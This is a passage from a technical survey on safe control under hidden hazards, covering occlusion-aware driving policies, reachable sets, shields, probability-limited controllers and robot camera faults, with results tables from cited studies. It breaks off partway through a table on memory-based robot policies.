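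Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, turn this comparison into a test. They call a representation *decision-sufficient* if the best controller that uses it has the same average loss as the best controller with full information. Where a representation fails the test, they split the extra loss of a trained controller into three parts:

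$$R_{\text{trained}} - R_{\text{full}} = (R_{\text{input}} - R_{\text{full}}) + (R_{\text{rules}} - R_{\text{input}}) + (R_{\text{trained}} - R_{\text{rules}}).$$

Here $R_{\text{full}}$ is the lowest average loss with full information, $R_{\text{input}}$ the lowest with the representation, $R_{\text{rules}}$ the lowest within the family of rules the controller can express, and $R_{\text{trained}}$ the controller's actual loss. A larger network can reduce the middle bracket and better training can reduce the last, but only a different input can reduce the first. For a car, a fair reference is the best policy that uses the complete history, since no representation can restore what the sensors missed. Compared with that policy, leaving out parked vehicles adds 0.4 to the loss per street in the example.

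Checking situations in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose a car has the same input in three situations. In the first, it can safely brake or swerve left. In the second, it can safely brake or swerve right. In the third, a lorry is close behind, so the car can safely swerve either way but not brake. Each pair shares a safe action, but no action is safe in all three. Li and Shen prove that with $m$ actions, a conflict that disappears when any one situation is removed involves at most $m$ situations. Checking pairs is therefore enough if the car can only slow down or continue.

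Their experiments used language models, not vehicles. A controller had to decide whether a model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller received the rules that applied and two on/off signals derived from the model's internal activity. On 96 situations rated by two people, the best possible controller with this input had a loss 0.117 higher than one with full information, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a second version of the signals, the gap was 0.108. Nobody appears to have applied this exact test to the driving representations below, but some of the experiments use a rougher version, removing one input and measuring the effect.

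### How accurate must a summary be?

Designers rarely know the best action in every situation, so they cannot check directly whether a summary keeps the right ones apart. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that uses predictions instead. A summary $z$ of the history $h$ is an *approximate information state* if, after every possible history and for every action $a$, it meets two requirements:

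- The reward predicted from $z$ and $a$ differs from the true expected reward by at most $\varepsilon$.
- The predicted probabilities of the next summary differ from the true ones by at most $\delta$.

Instead of checking the second requirement directly, a designer can check that the summary can be updated from its old value, the action and the new observation, and that it predicts the next observation well. An exact belief meets both requirements with no error. The condition also suits learned summaries, because a network can train on its prediction errors without receiving the hidden state.

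A policy that is optimal for the summary then has a limited loss. With $n$ steps left and no discounting, it loses at most

$$2n(\varepsilon + \rho\,\delta)$$

compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. If $\delta$ adds up the absolute differences in probability, $\rho$ is half the range of the predicted future reward. Bozkurt and colleagues derive their limit for certainty-equivalent policies from the same theory, and *AURA* (2026) applies the two requirements to the fixed-size memory of a robot policy.

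The limit is weak for rare, severe events. Suppose a summary predicts that nobody will step out when the true chance is 1%. The absolute differences add up to 0.02. If the penalty for a collision is 1000, $\rho$ is about 500, so this error allows a loss of 20 in one step, ten times the penalty for slowing down. To bring the limit down to 2, the summary would have to predict the chance to within 0.1 percentage points after every history, whereas training usually reduces the average error. A summary that makes the 0.02 error on one street in 20 has an average error of only 0.001.

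The limit also concerns expected reward. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar result for the worst case, which is closer to what safety requires, but tests it only on small examples.

Predicting everything that will happen can take more memory than acting well. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) studies the smallest memory that can reproduce a particular expert's behaviour. Such a memory can omit any fact the expert ignores, even one that affects what happens next. If the expert never slows down for parked vans, for example, the memory does not need to record them.

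### Maps with unknown cells

A basic occupancy grid marks each cell of the area around the car as free or occupied. To include hidden areas, the software traces a straight line from the sensor to each cell and marks the cell as unknown if an object blocks the line. Without this third value, the grid would show the cells behind a van as free, just like those on the empty road.

In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) gave such a map to learned policies. In a traffic simulator, a car had to turn left across two lanes while objects blocked its view. The other cars never braked for it, so overlooking one was likely to cause a collision. The table shows the results with obstructions 60 m long.

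| Policy | Collisions (%) | Completed turn (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, can only wait or go | 36.7 | 57.2 | 21.3 |
| Learned, can wait, creep or go | 7.1 | 92.9 | 16.0 |
| Learned, controls its speed freely | 11.1 | 88.9 | 9.9 |
| Hand-written rule with creeping | 0.0 | 83.1 | 28.9 |

A map of hidden areas is of limited use to a car that cannot move to a better viewpoint. All three learned policies received the unknown cells, but the one that could not creep still collided in more than a third of runs.

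The reward may explain why the other learned policies sometimes collided. Isele and colleagues describe a reward that subtracts 10 points for a collision and 0.01 for each 0.2 s step. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for a collision therefore equals the penalty for 200 seconds of waiting. The hand-written rule never collided, but it ran out of time in about one run in six.

An unknown cell also carries no information about how likely it is to contain somebody. The cells behind a van outside a school have the same value as those behind a van on a motorway. A policy has to learn the difference from other features of the scene, which it can do only if the map includes them.

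### Phantom agents

A phantom agent represents the unseen area as a specific threat. In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) placed one in each crossing lane at the point where the car's view ended, and assumed that it was approaching at the maximum allowed speed. The policy received the phantom's speed and distance in the same form as a real vehicle's. This takes a few numbers per lane instead of a grid, and it works for junctions of different shapes.

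Kamran and colleagues also changed the reward. At every step, their policy lost points unless the car could stop before the crossing lane or clear it before any other vehicle, real or phantom, arrived. A policy that lost points only for actual collisions tended to drive fast towards hidden areas and then stop abruptly. The policy penalised for risk slowed down more often and succeeded more often in four harder tests, including one with an obstruction very close to the junction.

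A planner that assumes a phantom vehicle at the edge of its view can make the car crawl or stop. Suppose the car needs 3.5 seconds to cross a lane and the phantom travels at 50 km/h. If the car can see 70 m along the lane, the phantom needs 5 seconds to arrive and the car can go, but if it can see only 40 m, the phantom needs 2.9 seconds and the car must wait. Waiting doesn't help, because the planner puts a new phantom at the edge of its view at every step, whereas a real vehicle would eventually pass.

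Kamran and colleagues found this problem in a hand-written policy that used the same phantoms. With sensors limited to 40 m, that policy could never verify that a movement was safe. Their learned policy still crossed, because its reward allowed some risk in exchange for progress. The phantoms therefore influenced the learned policy's actions but did not strictly limit them. Planners that treat phantoms as a strict limit calculate every position a hidden road user could reach.

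### Learning to move for a better view

In *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception* (2024), Jia, Shu and colleagues gave their policy the outline of the visible area as a polygon, along with the lanes and the recent paths of visible vehicles. The policy chose among manoeuvres lasting up to three seconds, which could include edging sideways to see past a lorry. A separate check stopped a manoeuvre if it came too close to the predicted path of a visible vehicle.

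The table covers 100 simulated trials in each of three settings: overtaking a slow lorry, crossing a T-junction with a blocked view, and crossing a crossroads with several obstructions. Each cell shows the percentage of successful runs, then the percentage with collisions.

| Planner | Overtaking | T-junction | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only visible vehicles | 63 / 37 | 54 / 46 | 23 / 77 |
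| Assumes the worst about hidden areas | 100 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| Game-theoretic planner from 2021 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 67 / 33 |
| Learned policy | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The worst-case planner never collided, but it usually failed to cross the junctions. All its overtaking runs counted as successes, though it stayed behind the lorry. The learned policy drove faster than the worst-case planner in every setting. It needed less than 0.1 seconds per decision, while the game-theoretic planner needed between 9 and 328 seconds.

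Zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The hidden vehicles also followed programmed behaviour, so the result does not show how the policy would perform around drivers who behave differently.

When Jia and colleagues removed the outline of the visible area, success at overtaking fell by 42%. Replacing the outline with a grid like the one Isele and colleagues used reduced success at the crossroads by 31%. These drops combine the first and last parts of Li and Shen's formula. A grid may contain nearly the same information as the outline but be harder for a network to learn from.

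Some of the 2026 driving work, including the models that Luo and colleagues trained, relies on images without a separate description of hidden areas. This avoids designing a representation, but the result then depends heavily on which obstructions appear in the training data.

### Tracks that outlast the sighting

When a road user who was visible disappears, the car has better information than a phantom provides. A *track* stores the road user's last known position and speed, and software extrapolates from them. Subramanian and colleagues give an example from machine maintenance that shows when such a record is enough. An operator can find out how worn a machine is only by stopping it for inspection. To decide when to inspect it again, the operator needs only its condition after the last inspection and the time since then. This summary has the same form however fast the machine wears out,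 so a learning algorithm can use it without knowing the rate of wear.

For a cyclist hidden behind a bus, a policy can keep track of the last sighting and the time since. But extrapolating from these to a single point can be dangerous. If the cyclist was riding at 5 m/s, the predicted position after four seconds is 20 m further on. If the cyclist has actually stopped behind the bus, that prediction is wrong, and the car may treat the space behind the bus as empty.

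A safer track stores a range of possible positions. If the cyclist's speed could be anything from 0 to 7 m/s, the range is 28 m long after four seconds. The software can then remove any part that comes into view and is empty, as in the belief update described earlier. A designer must also decide when to delete the track. Deleting it too early loses the cyclist, as Uber's software lost the pedestrian's previous positions. Keeping it too long makes the car brake for somebody who has turned into a side street.

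The main recent advance is in training networks to keep such tracks, using labels for hidden road users as Papais et al. did.

### Inferring hidden people from visible ones

If a driver in the next lane brakes for no visible reason, that is evidence that the driver may have seen a pedestrian who is hidden from the car. In *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors*, Mun, Itkina and colleagues (2022) trained a small robot to use such evidence in a simulated crowd of six people. The people avoided one another but ignored the robot. The robot could detect people only within 3 m and could not see past those in front.

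During training, one network compressed a complete map of the crowd into a short code. Another network received only the robot's partial maps from the last second and learned to produce the same code. The robot's policy used the second network's code, so it needed the complete map only in training. The researchers tested each version of the policy in 500 runs. All the versions in the table used one second of past maps.

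| What the robot could see | Trained to match the code | Collisions (%) | Reached goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby, unobstructed people | No | 18 | 82 |
| Nearby, unobstructed people | Yes | 9 | 91 |
| Everyone | No | 13 | 87 |
| Everyone | Yes | At most 3 | 97 |

Training on the code halved collisions for the robot with a partial view, but some of the benefit probably came from a better-trained network rather than from inferring hidden people. The same training reduced collisions by at least 10 percentage points for the robot that could see everyone and had nobody to infer.

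The inferred maps were also only slightly more accurate than the partial maps the robot started with, with an overall map error of 441 compared with 443. When Mun and colleagues trained the network to make the maps more accurate, the robot navigated worse. In the examples they examined, the network emphasised hidden people who might cross the robot's path over those walking away. Decision sufficiency would suggest this, since the robot does not need the exact position of people who will not cross its path.

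In a demonstration with a real robot, three people suddenly turned right. The robot inferred from this that a person was hidden on the left, and it avoided that person. One demonstration cannot show how often such inferences are right.

The method fails when visible people do not react to the hidden hazard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is about to cross in front of the next lane. A driver there brakes with probability 0.9 if somebody is crossing and 0.1 otherwise. If the driver does not brake, the chance falls to

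$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.012 .$$

But if half the drivers are distracted or cannot see the pedestrian either, drivers overall brake for a pedestrian only half the time, and the correct figure is about 0.058. A car that assumes every driver is attentive would underestimate the risk almost fivefold. Steady traffic is a much weaker reason to speed up than sudden braking is to slow down.

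### Memory stores for robot arms

A robot arm often has to remember an object it saw earlier, such as a ball now hidden under one of several identical cups. *M²-WAM* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a memory that keeps the first image and the most recent ones in detail and compresses the rest into a store of fixed size. The memory also keeps a similar record of the arm's movements, which can show what happened between images.

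The compressed store works like a table of numbers that the network searches by content. A new entry has a key $k$, which describes what it is about, and a value $v$. If $u$ is what the store returned for that key before, it returns

$$u' = (1-\beta)\,u + w \odot v$$

afterwards, where the network chooses the erasure rate $\beta$ and the weights $w$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching numbers. With $\beta = 0.9$, a tenth of the old content remains. The whole store also fades with time, at rates the network controls. A memory that fades slowly may still contain the ball's old position after somebody has moved the cups, while one that fades quickly may lose the ball altogether.

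On nine simulated tasks that require memory, the average success rates were as follows.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 4.6 |
| Complete memory system | 65.8 |
| Without the compressed store | 38.9 |
| Without recent detailed images | 22.3 |
| Without the record of movements | 14.3 |
| Everything kept uncompressed | 3.9 |

Keeping every past entry in memory worked no better than keeping none. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the old entries drew attention away from the current image and made the relevant entries harder to find. Storing only selected images, called key frames, reduces this problem.

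The record of movements helped a great deal. To discourage the policy from copying itself, the researchers added noise to the recorded movements and hid some of the stored images during training.

In a separate shell game, where the arm had to find an object under one of several cups, memory raised success from 30% to 98%. On three tasks with a real arm, average success was 88.7% with memory and 4.7% without it. Memory made almost no difference on a general set of tasks where the current image was usually enough. On a button-pressing task that requires memory, the complete system succeeded only 18% of the time, partly because the underlying policy had trouble reading characters, which memory could not make up for. None of these tests measured harm.

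## Can safety be guaranteed against hazards that cannot be seen?

A guarantee is a mathematical proof that covers every case meeting its assumptions, whereas a test shows only how a policy behaved in the cases tested. Some guarantees rule out collisions by the car entirely, while others only limit the chance of one or the average amount of harm.

Most of the methods below leave the learned policy unchanged and check or restrict its actions, so the safety proof does not depend on what the network has learned.

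### Everywhere a hidden road user could be

A *reachable set* contains every position that a road user could reach by a given time. If a road user is in a hidden region now and moves no faster than $\bar v$, then after $s$ seconds they are within a distance $\bar v s$ of that region. The planner expands the region by this distance, adds a margin for the size of the car and the road user, and keeps the car out of the enlarged region. Unlike a belief, a reachable set contains no probabilities and only classes each position as possible or impossible.

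The region where a hidden vehicle could be would soon fill the road if it only expanded, so the software also removes every part that comes into view and is empty. Suppose a car can see 40 m up an empty side road before a lorry blocks the view. Any approaching vehicle must have been at least 40 m away at that moment. At 50 km/h it needs about 2.9 seconds to reach the junction, so the car can cross if it clears the lane before then. A planner that had discarded the earlier view would have to assume that a vehicle could be right behind the lorry.

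Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, measured how much this kind of memory helps in eight recorded traffic scenes. They sampled possible hidden vehicles and pedestrians, traced each one backwards in time, and discarded any whose path would have crossed space that the car had seen to be empty. Checking 20 past frames instead of one left only 18% fewer possibilities. Sampling alone cannot guarantee safety, because it may miss a dangerous case.

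### Keeping a safe stop available

The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* combines reachable sets with an emergency stop. Every 0.2 seconds it plans the car's speed for the next five seconds, in five stages. At each stage it does the following:

1. It generates many candidate speed profiles.
2. It rejects any that would hit visible traffic, assuming that this traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area. This is the "hope" condition.
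3. It rejects any that would not leave the car a safe stop. Full braking, starting 0.2 seconds late, must avoid every position in the reachable sets. This is the "prepare" condition.
4. It keeps the best candidate in each of 32 speed ranges and extends those to the next stage.

The car then follows the best complete plan. If no candidate passes, it makes the stop it checked in the previous cycle. The car starts with a safe stop available and accepts only plans that leave it another safe stop, so it always has one.

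For later stages, the planner uses the view the car will have by then. If nobody has emerged, the newly visible road is empty and the reachable set is smaller. The car can therefore plan to drive through a place that it cannot yet confirm is empty, as long as it will be able to stop if somebody is there.

In the simulation, a car with a target speed of 15 m/s approached a hill crest at 14 m/s. Its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m. With braking at 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, the stopping-distance formula gives a maximum safe speed of 11.3 m/s on the crest. The researchers compared three versions of the planner, both with and without a stationary vehicle hidden beyond the crest.

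The version that ignored hidden traffic stayed close to 15 m/s, where its stopping distance is 25.5 m, and could not stop in time. A second version used the same planning but added a separate reachable-set check that could override it. It drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a vehicle was there. It stopped just in time for the hidden vehicle, but on the empty road it sped up again until the check next intervened. The full planner slowed down early. It stopped in time for the hidden vehicle and needed no emergency intervention on the empty road.

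The simulation illustrates the method in one lane but does not measure how often it works. The proof assumes that the car detects everything in view. In the simulation, hidden vehicles could only stand still or move forwards, so the guarantee would not cover an oncoming driver overtaking on the crest. The paper's motivating examples are harder cases: three collisions at intersections, in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV hid another road user from a Waymo car.

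### A filter for any controller

*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates the safety check from the planner, using a filter that can adjust commands from any controller. The filter expands the hidden regions at an assumed top speed and simulates a short backup manoeuvre that moves the robot away from them. It then picks the command closest to the original that keeps this manoeuvre free of collisions. This took 1.6 to 4.5 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 7 to 187 for the planners in the same test.

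According to the proof, a robot that starts with a usable backup manoeuvre always keeps one. In simulated crowds, however, the filter often failed. At the highest densities, one type of robot reached its goal in 86% of 100 trials and another in 70%. In the other trials, the robot collided or had no admissible command. These were still the best results among the methods that strictly enforced all their constraints.

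The theorem applies only if the robot still has a usable backup manoeuvre whenever the software recomputes the hidden regions, and a crowd can easily break this condition. A moving obstacle can suddenly hide an area close to the robot, and the filter cannot prevent that. The software also checks the backup manoeuvre only at separate moments, so it can miss a collision that would happen between checks. Either problem could explain some of the failures. When Kim and colleagues relaxed the condition on where the backup manoeuvre must end, success improved in the denser tests with the second robot, but the proof no longer applied.

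### Shields that track what is possible

A shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined shields with deep reinforcement learning for agents that cannot see the full state. The software tracks which states are still possible. For the parked van, these are "nobody", "somebody in the near half" and "somebody in the far half". Once the near half comes into view and is empty, only "nobody" and "somebody in the far half" remain.

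The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid harm afterwards, whatever the true state is and whatever the agent observes next. The policy chooses among the allowed actions during and after training.

To compute a shield, a designer has to know which events are possible but not how likely they are, which helps when the probabilities are uncertain. For the van outside a school, the possible states and the allowed actions are the same whether the risk is 0.10 or 0.30. But the shield also cannot treat a remote risk as negligible. If a detector sometimes misses a pedestrian in plain view, an image showing nobody can never rule out a pedestrian. The designer must then either assume the detector is perfect or accept a car that can never treat a road as clear.

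Carr and colleagues tested the method in six small grid worlds, where an agent had to avoid traps, moving robots or running out of fuel. The table shows the average number of safety violations over 5,000 episodes, with at most one per episode.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
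| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated the safety rule in 63% of training episodes. After the shield was gradually switched off, the policy retained most of the cautious behaviour the shield had enforced, but it still committed five violations, which shows that safety is guaranteed only while the shield is on.

Shields often made training faster too, because fewer episodes ended in a crash before the agent could learn how to reach its goal. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. The benefit was small in a game where the agent had to escape a faster robot. A shield forbids dangerous actions but does not guide the agent towards its goal, and an agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one.

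### Shields for larger problems

The number of possible sets of states doubles with every additional state, so a maze with only 65 states has about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides the world into parts and computes a shield for each. Each part includes the squares outside its border that the agent could enter in one move, so that its shield can block a dangerous exit. The agent may take only actions that every local shield allows.

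Dividing the shield cut the computation from 105 minutes to 25 for a maze with 257 states. For one with 401 states, the single shield exceeded the time limit of about 28 hours, while the divided one took 27 minutes. The researchers describe the gain as two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment, but the largest complete model they list has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that a single shield could handle. Even that model has far fewer states than the roughly 10¹⁸ combinations behind six parked vans.

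Neither kind of shield allowed any violations. During training, agents with divided shields reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for those with a single shield. After training, agents with either kind of shield succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 40% for unshielded agents. The researchers chose the divisions by hand, and suggest that software could find them by looking for regions with few connections to each other.

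### Limiting the probability of a collision

Wang and colleagues allow a small risk. Let $\Psi$ be the probability that the car avoids a collision over the next few seconds, given what it can observe. The aim is to keep $\Psi$ at or above $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the risk that the designer accepts. The controller must satisfy

$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,\bigl(\Psi - (1-\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

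where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $\Psi$ is well above the limit, it may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and below the limit it has to rise.

The probability depends on the car's position $p$ and speed $v$, and the controller chooses the acceleration $u$. The condition therefore becomes

$$\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial v}\,u + \frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial p}\,v \ge -\alpha\,\bigl(\Psi - (1-\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

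Since $u$ appears only once, multiplied by a known number, the condition sets an upper or lower limit on the acceleration. Suppose the car is travelling at 4 m/s, $\Psi$ is 0.86 and the limit on $\Psi$ is 0.90. Driving 1 m/s faster would lower $\Psi$ by 0.05, and being a metre closer to the crossing would lower it by 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the condition is $-0.05u - 0.04 \ge 0.008$, so the car must brake at 0.96 m/s² or harder.

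The researchers estimated $\Psi$ by simulation. For each starting position and speed on a grid, they ran many trials in which pedestrians stepped out from behind a truck at random times. The simulated car drove normally until it saw a pedestrian, then braked. They used the share of trials without a collision as the estimate of $\Psi$, and compared neighbouring grid points to find how $\Psi$ changes with position and speed. The car looks up these values as it drives.

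They tested the controller in the CARLA simulator, at the junction where TransFuser had often failed. The table averages the results over five combinations of starting position and speed, with 50 trials each.

| Controller | Trials without a collision (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | 99.2 | 21.6 |
| Brakes whenever there is any risk | 99.2 | 37.7 |
| Always stops at the junction | 96.0 | 29.9 |
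| Reachable-set planner | 89.2 | 33.6 |
| Tracks a fixed speed | 80.0 | 17.7 |
| TransFuser, the learned network | 62.6 | 22.6 |

The controller with the probability limit had as few collisions as the one that braked at any risk, and took a little over half as long. But the test pedestrians followed the same timing and walking speed as those used to estimate $\Psi$, so the test does not show what happens when the model is wrong.

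The limits in these tests were also very loose. An $\varepsilon$ of 5% or 10% allows one collision in every 20 or 10 crossings, although the car collided only about once in 125. A real car would need a much smaller $\varepsilon$, which is hard to verify by simulation. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million takes about three million collision-free trials for each point on the grid.

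The theorem requires the condition to hold at every step, but the published algorithm applies it only when $\Psi$ is at or below the limit. If $\Psi$ were 0.95 in the example above, the condition would already require braking at 0.6 m/s², while the algorithm would leave the car's normal command unchanged.

### Limiting average harm during learning

A guarantee can also apply to the learning algorithm itself. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that receives a reward and a separate cost, for instance 1 for every step in an unsafe place. The agent has to maximise its reward while keeping the expected discounted cost below a limit. It uses a window containing its last $l$ actions, the observations between them and the current observation.

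The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy on a combined score, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It then raises $\lambda$ if the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers $\lambda$ if the cost is below it.

Like the proof by Liu and colleagues, theirs assumes that old information loses its value exponentially fast. Each new action and observation must shrink the difference between any two beliefs to at most a fraction $q < 1$ of what it was. Using a window instead of the full history then changes the expected reward or cost by at most

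$$\delta(l) = \frac{2q^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Zaccaria and colleagues prove a limit on how far the cost exceeds its target, averaged over all the policies produced during training. The excess comes from the short window, errors in estimating action values, and stopping after a limited number of updates. The part due to stopping shrinks with the square root of the number of updates. A similar limit applies to the lost reward.

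The algorithm was tested on a grid of 49 squares, where the agent received only rough signals such as "edge" or "near hazard". One in ten of these signals was random. The cost limit was 0.692, and the results are averages over 10,000 updates.

| Past actions in the window | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.299 |
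| 4 | 3.33 | 0.237 |

A longer history improved both reward and safety. Without the longer history, the cost was about twice the limit, and with four past actions it was still a third above the limit. A belief-based planner that knew the full model earned a reward of 3.43 while staying within the limit. Training with a stricter limit reduced the cost further but also lowered the reward.

The theorem guarantees little for windows this short. With the discount factor of 0.9 used here, the bound $\delta(l)$ is $200q^l$, while the total cost cannot exceed 10. For a window of four actions, the bound is therefore informative only if $q$ is below about 0.47. If $q$ were 0.7, the window would need 22 past actions to bring the bound below 0.1. With four possible actions and five possible observations, there are about $2 \times 10^{29}$ windows of that length, and the algorithm stores a separate rule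 for each.

The parked van can violate the assumption about old information here too. The guarantee holds only on average over training, so any single policy, including the final one, may exceed the limit.

### When the assumptions are wrong

A safety guarantee can fail if a pedestrian moves faster than it assumes. Suppose a pedestrian comes into view one metre to the side of the car's path, and the car must stop before the pedestrian reaches that path. If the pedestrian walks at 1 m/s, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, the car has one second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², it can approach at up to 5.6 m/s, or 12.5 mph. A child running at 3 m/s would reach the path in a third of a second, when the car would still be moving at about 10 mph. To stop in time for the child, the car would have to approach at about 2 mph.

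The model of the car also matters. The reachable-set planner in the CARLA test used the correct walking speed for pedestrians but still collided in about one trial in ten. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an inaccurate model of how the car moves.

Many reachable sets also rely on traffic rules to stay small. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses reachable sets to check driving decisions made by a language model, guarantees safety only for behaviour consistent with its assumed rules and models. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* likewise covers hidden road users who follow the rules. In the crashes described earlier, the girl in Santa Monica and the woman in Tempe were crossing away from a crosswalk, and the woman in San Francisco was crossing against the signal. If the rules in the model exclude such crossings, the guarantee does not cover these people. A map that leaves out a driveway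 behind a hedge can cause the same problem, because the reachable set may contain no car coming out of it.

If a shield only has to prevent harm, its model may include events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can. For example, if the model leaves out the possibility that a cyclist turns round behind a bus, the shield may allow the car to move into the place where the cyclist reappears. If the shield also has to ensure that the agent can reach its goal, the possible events in the model must match those in reality exactly.

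A probability limit depends on how often pedestrians appear. Suppose the model assumes that one van in ten hides a pedestrian, and that half of these encounters would end in a collision. The estimated chance of passing a van safely is then 95%. Outside a school, where three vans in ten might hide a pedestrian, the true chance would be 85%.

### Can a car that allows for everything still move?

Assuming faster pedestrians and more possible events makes a guarantee more robust but slows the car down. Wang and colleagues argue that avoiding every possible hidden road user may be infeasible or far too slow, since a car that accepts no risk might have to wait until it can see the whole hidden area. In their test, a controller that braked at any risk took 16 seconds longer per crossing than theirs. However, it braked equally hard for every risk, large or small, so the comparison overstates the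 delay caused by worst-case planning.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* argues that better planning can remove much of the delay without weakening the guarantee. Remembering which areas were empty makes the reachable sets smaller, and predicting the future view lets the car keep moving towards a hidden area as long as it can still stop. The tests by Jia and colleagues support this for the T-junction, where the game-theoretic planner anticipated a better view and always crossed, while the purely worst-case planner usually failed to. At the crossroads, though, the game-theoretic planner sometimes collided.

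Tan and colleagues suggest another way to reduce unnecessary caution. A hidden vehicle that would hit the car on its present course may pose little danger if the car can easily avoid it. In six of their eight scenes, they found a hidden vehicle that would have caused a collision if the car had not responded, but that the car could have avoided. Their search for a response used the hidden vehicle's entire path, which a real car would not know, so a real car would avoid fewer of these vehicles.

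These replies work best for hidden vehicles at junctions, which are often some distance away and come into view as the car edges forward. They help much less with a child behind a parked van, a metre from the car's path. The car may not detect the child until it is almost alongside, so the speed that is safe in the worst case is about 2 mph. No city could run its traffic at that speed past every parked van, so on such streets the designer has to accept some risk and estimate how likely a child is to be there.

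## What if a sensor fails or someone hides the hazard on purpose?

An estimate of how likely a child is to be behind a van relies on sensors that work, or at least fail at random. Suppose a camera loses one frame in ten at random, and the car can stop in time only if it detects a pedestrian in one particular frame. The camera will lose that frame 10% of the time, but an opponent who can delete a single frame will always choose that one.

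Sensor faults can also be more likely when driving is already dangerous. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists raindrops on the lens among its camera faults. Rain also makes the road slippery, so the camera's view gets worse when the car needs more distance to stop.

A belief built on ordinary error rates can then be badly wrong. The earlier detector misses one visible pedestrian in ten, so if the chance of a pedestrian at a crossing is 10%, one image that shows nobody lowers that chance to about 1.1%. But if an opponent removes every pedestrian from the image, an image that shows nobody carries no information, and the correct probability is still 10%. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, point out that a standard POMDP cannot represent such an opponent.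 Its observation probabilities are fixed, whereas an opponent can change strategy.

### Black images and frozen images

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested what robot arms do when a camera fails. One camera showed the whole scene and another sat on the arm's wrist. The researchers either turned one camera's image black or froze it at its last frame. They measured success and several signs of physical danger. The table shows results for the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, with the fault present from the start, as percentages of episodes.

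| Camera fault | Success | Moved another object | Sustained force above 100 N | Joint exceeded its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene, black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene, frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist, black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist, frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

Frozen images were far more dangerous than black ones. A frozen image is a valid picture of an earlier moment, whereas a black one looks unlike any normal view. For the first 20 steps after the wrist image froze, the arm moved in almost the same direction as it would have with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, the two directions were unrelated. The violent movements probably happened partly because the frozen image never showed the arm arriving, so the policy kept commanding it to move.

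When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed on an object, the arm dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes if the image went black and 2.0% if it froze. Without the sensors that report the arm's own position, the rate with a black image rose to 28.7%. These sensors partly made up for the missing view of the arm but could not do so for the object.

On a real robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras. It succeeded in nine when the scene camera's image was black, five when that image was frozen, and none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something it should not have, which the success rate alone does not show.

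### Can memory fill the gaps?

When an observation is missing, a policy without memory has nothing to act on. *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025) measured how much memory helps. At each step, a simulated robot arm received either its normal readings or a row of zeros. Two of the policies had recurrent memory. One used an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and the other used a simpler design called a state-space model. The table shows success rates in per cent for different shares of observations received.

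| Task | Policy | All | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | Memoryless | 46.2 | 23.6 | 1.0 |
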